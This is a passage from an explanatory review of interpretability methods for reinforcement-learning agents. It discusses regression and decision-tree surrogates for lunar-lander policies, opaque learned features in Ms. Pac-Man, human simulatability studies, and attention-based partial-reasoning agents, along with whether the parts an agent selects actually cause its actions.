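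The same formula shows why this copy crashes. If the lander in that example falls at 0.5 instead, f rises to about 2.91, and the lander fires the right engine (action 3) rather than the main one (action 2). The regression treats action 3 as a larger amount of action 2 because its output is an arbitrary action number, even though every input has a clear meaning. Logistic regression avoids this by giving each action its own formula and choosing the action with the highest score, and it retained 99.1% of the PPO policy's return.

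The tree for the PPO lander is easier to follow. One printed path fires the main engine if v_y is at most −0.1 and ω is at most 0.02, so a lander that is falling and not turning much in the positive direction slows its descent. However, Qian and colleagues pruned the printed trees to a depth of three and used the full trees to calculate returns and fidelity, including the 81.8%. Below that depth, the full tree may test other features, such as altitude, and fire a different engine in some of those states.

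Vertical velocity is the most influential input for all three landers according to the Shapley values, which is plausible. But in the linear formula fitted to the DQN policy, its coefficient is −0.03, the smallest of the eight. Someone who read only that formula would conclude that falling speed barely affects the agent's actions. The action numbering could again be responsible. If the policy fires the main engine when the lander is falling fast and alternates between the side engines when it is falling slowly, the average action number is 2 in both cases, so a linear fit shows no effect.

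### Ms. Pac-Man: sixteen features without names

The printed path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree has the same form:

```
feature 13 > 0.81
feature 7 <= 1.97
feature 11 <= 20.08
-> action 7
```

A person can follow these tests as easily as the lander's, but can't tell from them whether the agent is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. The network learned the 16 features because they were useful for choosing actions, and nothing in training made any of them correspond to an object. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in both papers and suggest using models trained on images and text to obtain features with meanings.

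They also asked a language model to explain the path in terms of the game. It only repeated that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs, because it had no information from which to infer more.

Even the ranking of such features is hard to use. In the 2025 paper, features numbered above 10 contributed most in Ms. Pac-Man, but the numbering of a network's learned features is arbitrary. Feature 12 ranked first for that paper's PPO agent, and the 2025 tree starts by comparing it with 14,173. The 2026 tree starts by comparing feature 13 with 0.81. A different network can learn different features, so neither the feature numbers nor the thresholds carry over to it.

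Both papers tested people, 30 in the first study and 50 in the second. Participants saw a Ms. Pac-Man tree, worked out its action in four states and rated how much they trusted it. In one question, feature 2 is about 6,188, feature 4 is 765 and feature 12 is 6,893. The correct answer under the 2025 tree is action 7, and a person can find it without ever having seen the game. The test therefore measures whether people can carry out the policy's last few steps, which is simulatability in the narrowest sense. The ReShap paper prints the same kind of question, with values in the thousands that fit the 2025 tree but not its own.

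Those steps are also a small part of the computation. To play, the tree still needs the network that turns 28,224 pixels into 16 features, and that network is not interpretable. If the network stopped detecting a ghost, inspecting the tree would not reveal the failure.

Kohler and colleagues avoided this problem in their evaluation by giving their Atari policies lists of objects. These inputs have names, but there are 188 of them for Space Invaders and 452 for Breakout. An explanation based on them can be meaningful, but it may be longer than one based on sixteen features that nobody can interpret.

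### An agent that selects parts of the scene

Kohler and colleagues' third example of feature importance analysis, besides the work on piecewise-linear policies and walking robots, takes the other approach. Alver and Precup (2024), in *An Attentive Approach for Building Partial Reasoning Agents from Pixels*, build an agent that plans with a learned simulator, a model that predicts what will happen after each action. The agent works from pixels in three stages:

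1. It divides the scene into distinct aspects, without anyone labeling them.
2. It selects the aspects that are relevant at the moment.
3. It passes only those to the simulator and plans with them.

The selection changes with the situation. In a made-up game, an agent heading for a key might give the simulator the player, the key and a locked door, but leave out a monster in another room. A person can look at the selected parts to see what the agent takes into account when planning.

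This design is mainly meant to help the agent generalize. Alver and Precup (2023) had argued that a model of every aspect of an environment is poorly suited to robust planning, and proposed modeling only what matters for good decisions. *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Precup co-wrote, describes a related agent with a bottleneck that limits how many objects it attends to. The 2024 agent generalized effectively in tasks with high-dimensional input, and Alver and Precup checked their design choices with ablations, which remove or replace parts of the agent.

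The selection shows which parts of the scene the agent plans with, but unlike a tree or a formula, it doesn't let a person follow how the simulator gets from those parts to an action. If such an agent selected the opponent's paddle in Pong, the selection would be as ambiguous as the importance maps.

### Whether the selected parts cause the behavior

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) argues that we can be more confident that highlighted regions cause an agent's actions when attention is built into the agent than when a method is applied afterward. The argument is partly convincing because built-in attention is part of the computation that produces the action. How confident we can be depends on the kind of attention. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes methods that give every region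 a weight from methods that divide the image into patches and score each one, in some cases passing on only the highest-scoring patches.

When regions are weighted, one with a low weight can still dominate the sum. A region with a weight of 0.99 and a value of 2 contributes about 2, while a region with a weight of 0.01 and a value of 500 contributes 5, even though it would barely show on a map of the weights. Hard selection prevents this because discarded regions contribute nothing to the later steps.

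Discarded parts can still influence the action by affecting what the agent selects. In the made-up game, the agent has to look at the monster to decide that it is irrelevant. If the monster came closer, the agent might select it and turn back, so the monster's position matters even when the simulator doesn't receive it. The HyperCombinator's gate has the same problem. A selected part may also have no effect on the action, if the plan would be the same without it.

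Alver and Precup use qualitative analyses to support the claim that their agents focus on the relevant aspects, and such analyses can show that the selection looks sensible. Their generalization results are indirect evidence, because an agent that keeps performing well when part of its environment changes probably doesn't depend much on that part. A direct test would change one thing in the scene at a time and record both the selection and the action. If moving the key changes the action but repainting the wall does not, then the action depends on the key's position and not on the wall's color, at least in that state.

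Removing parts of the image before the agent sees it gives a firmer guarantee that the agent doesn't use them. In the masking study by Blüml and colleagues, the deleted background could not have influenced any action, though any of the remaining objects could have.
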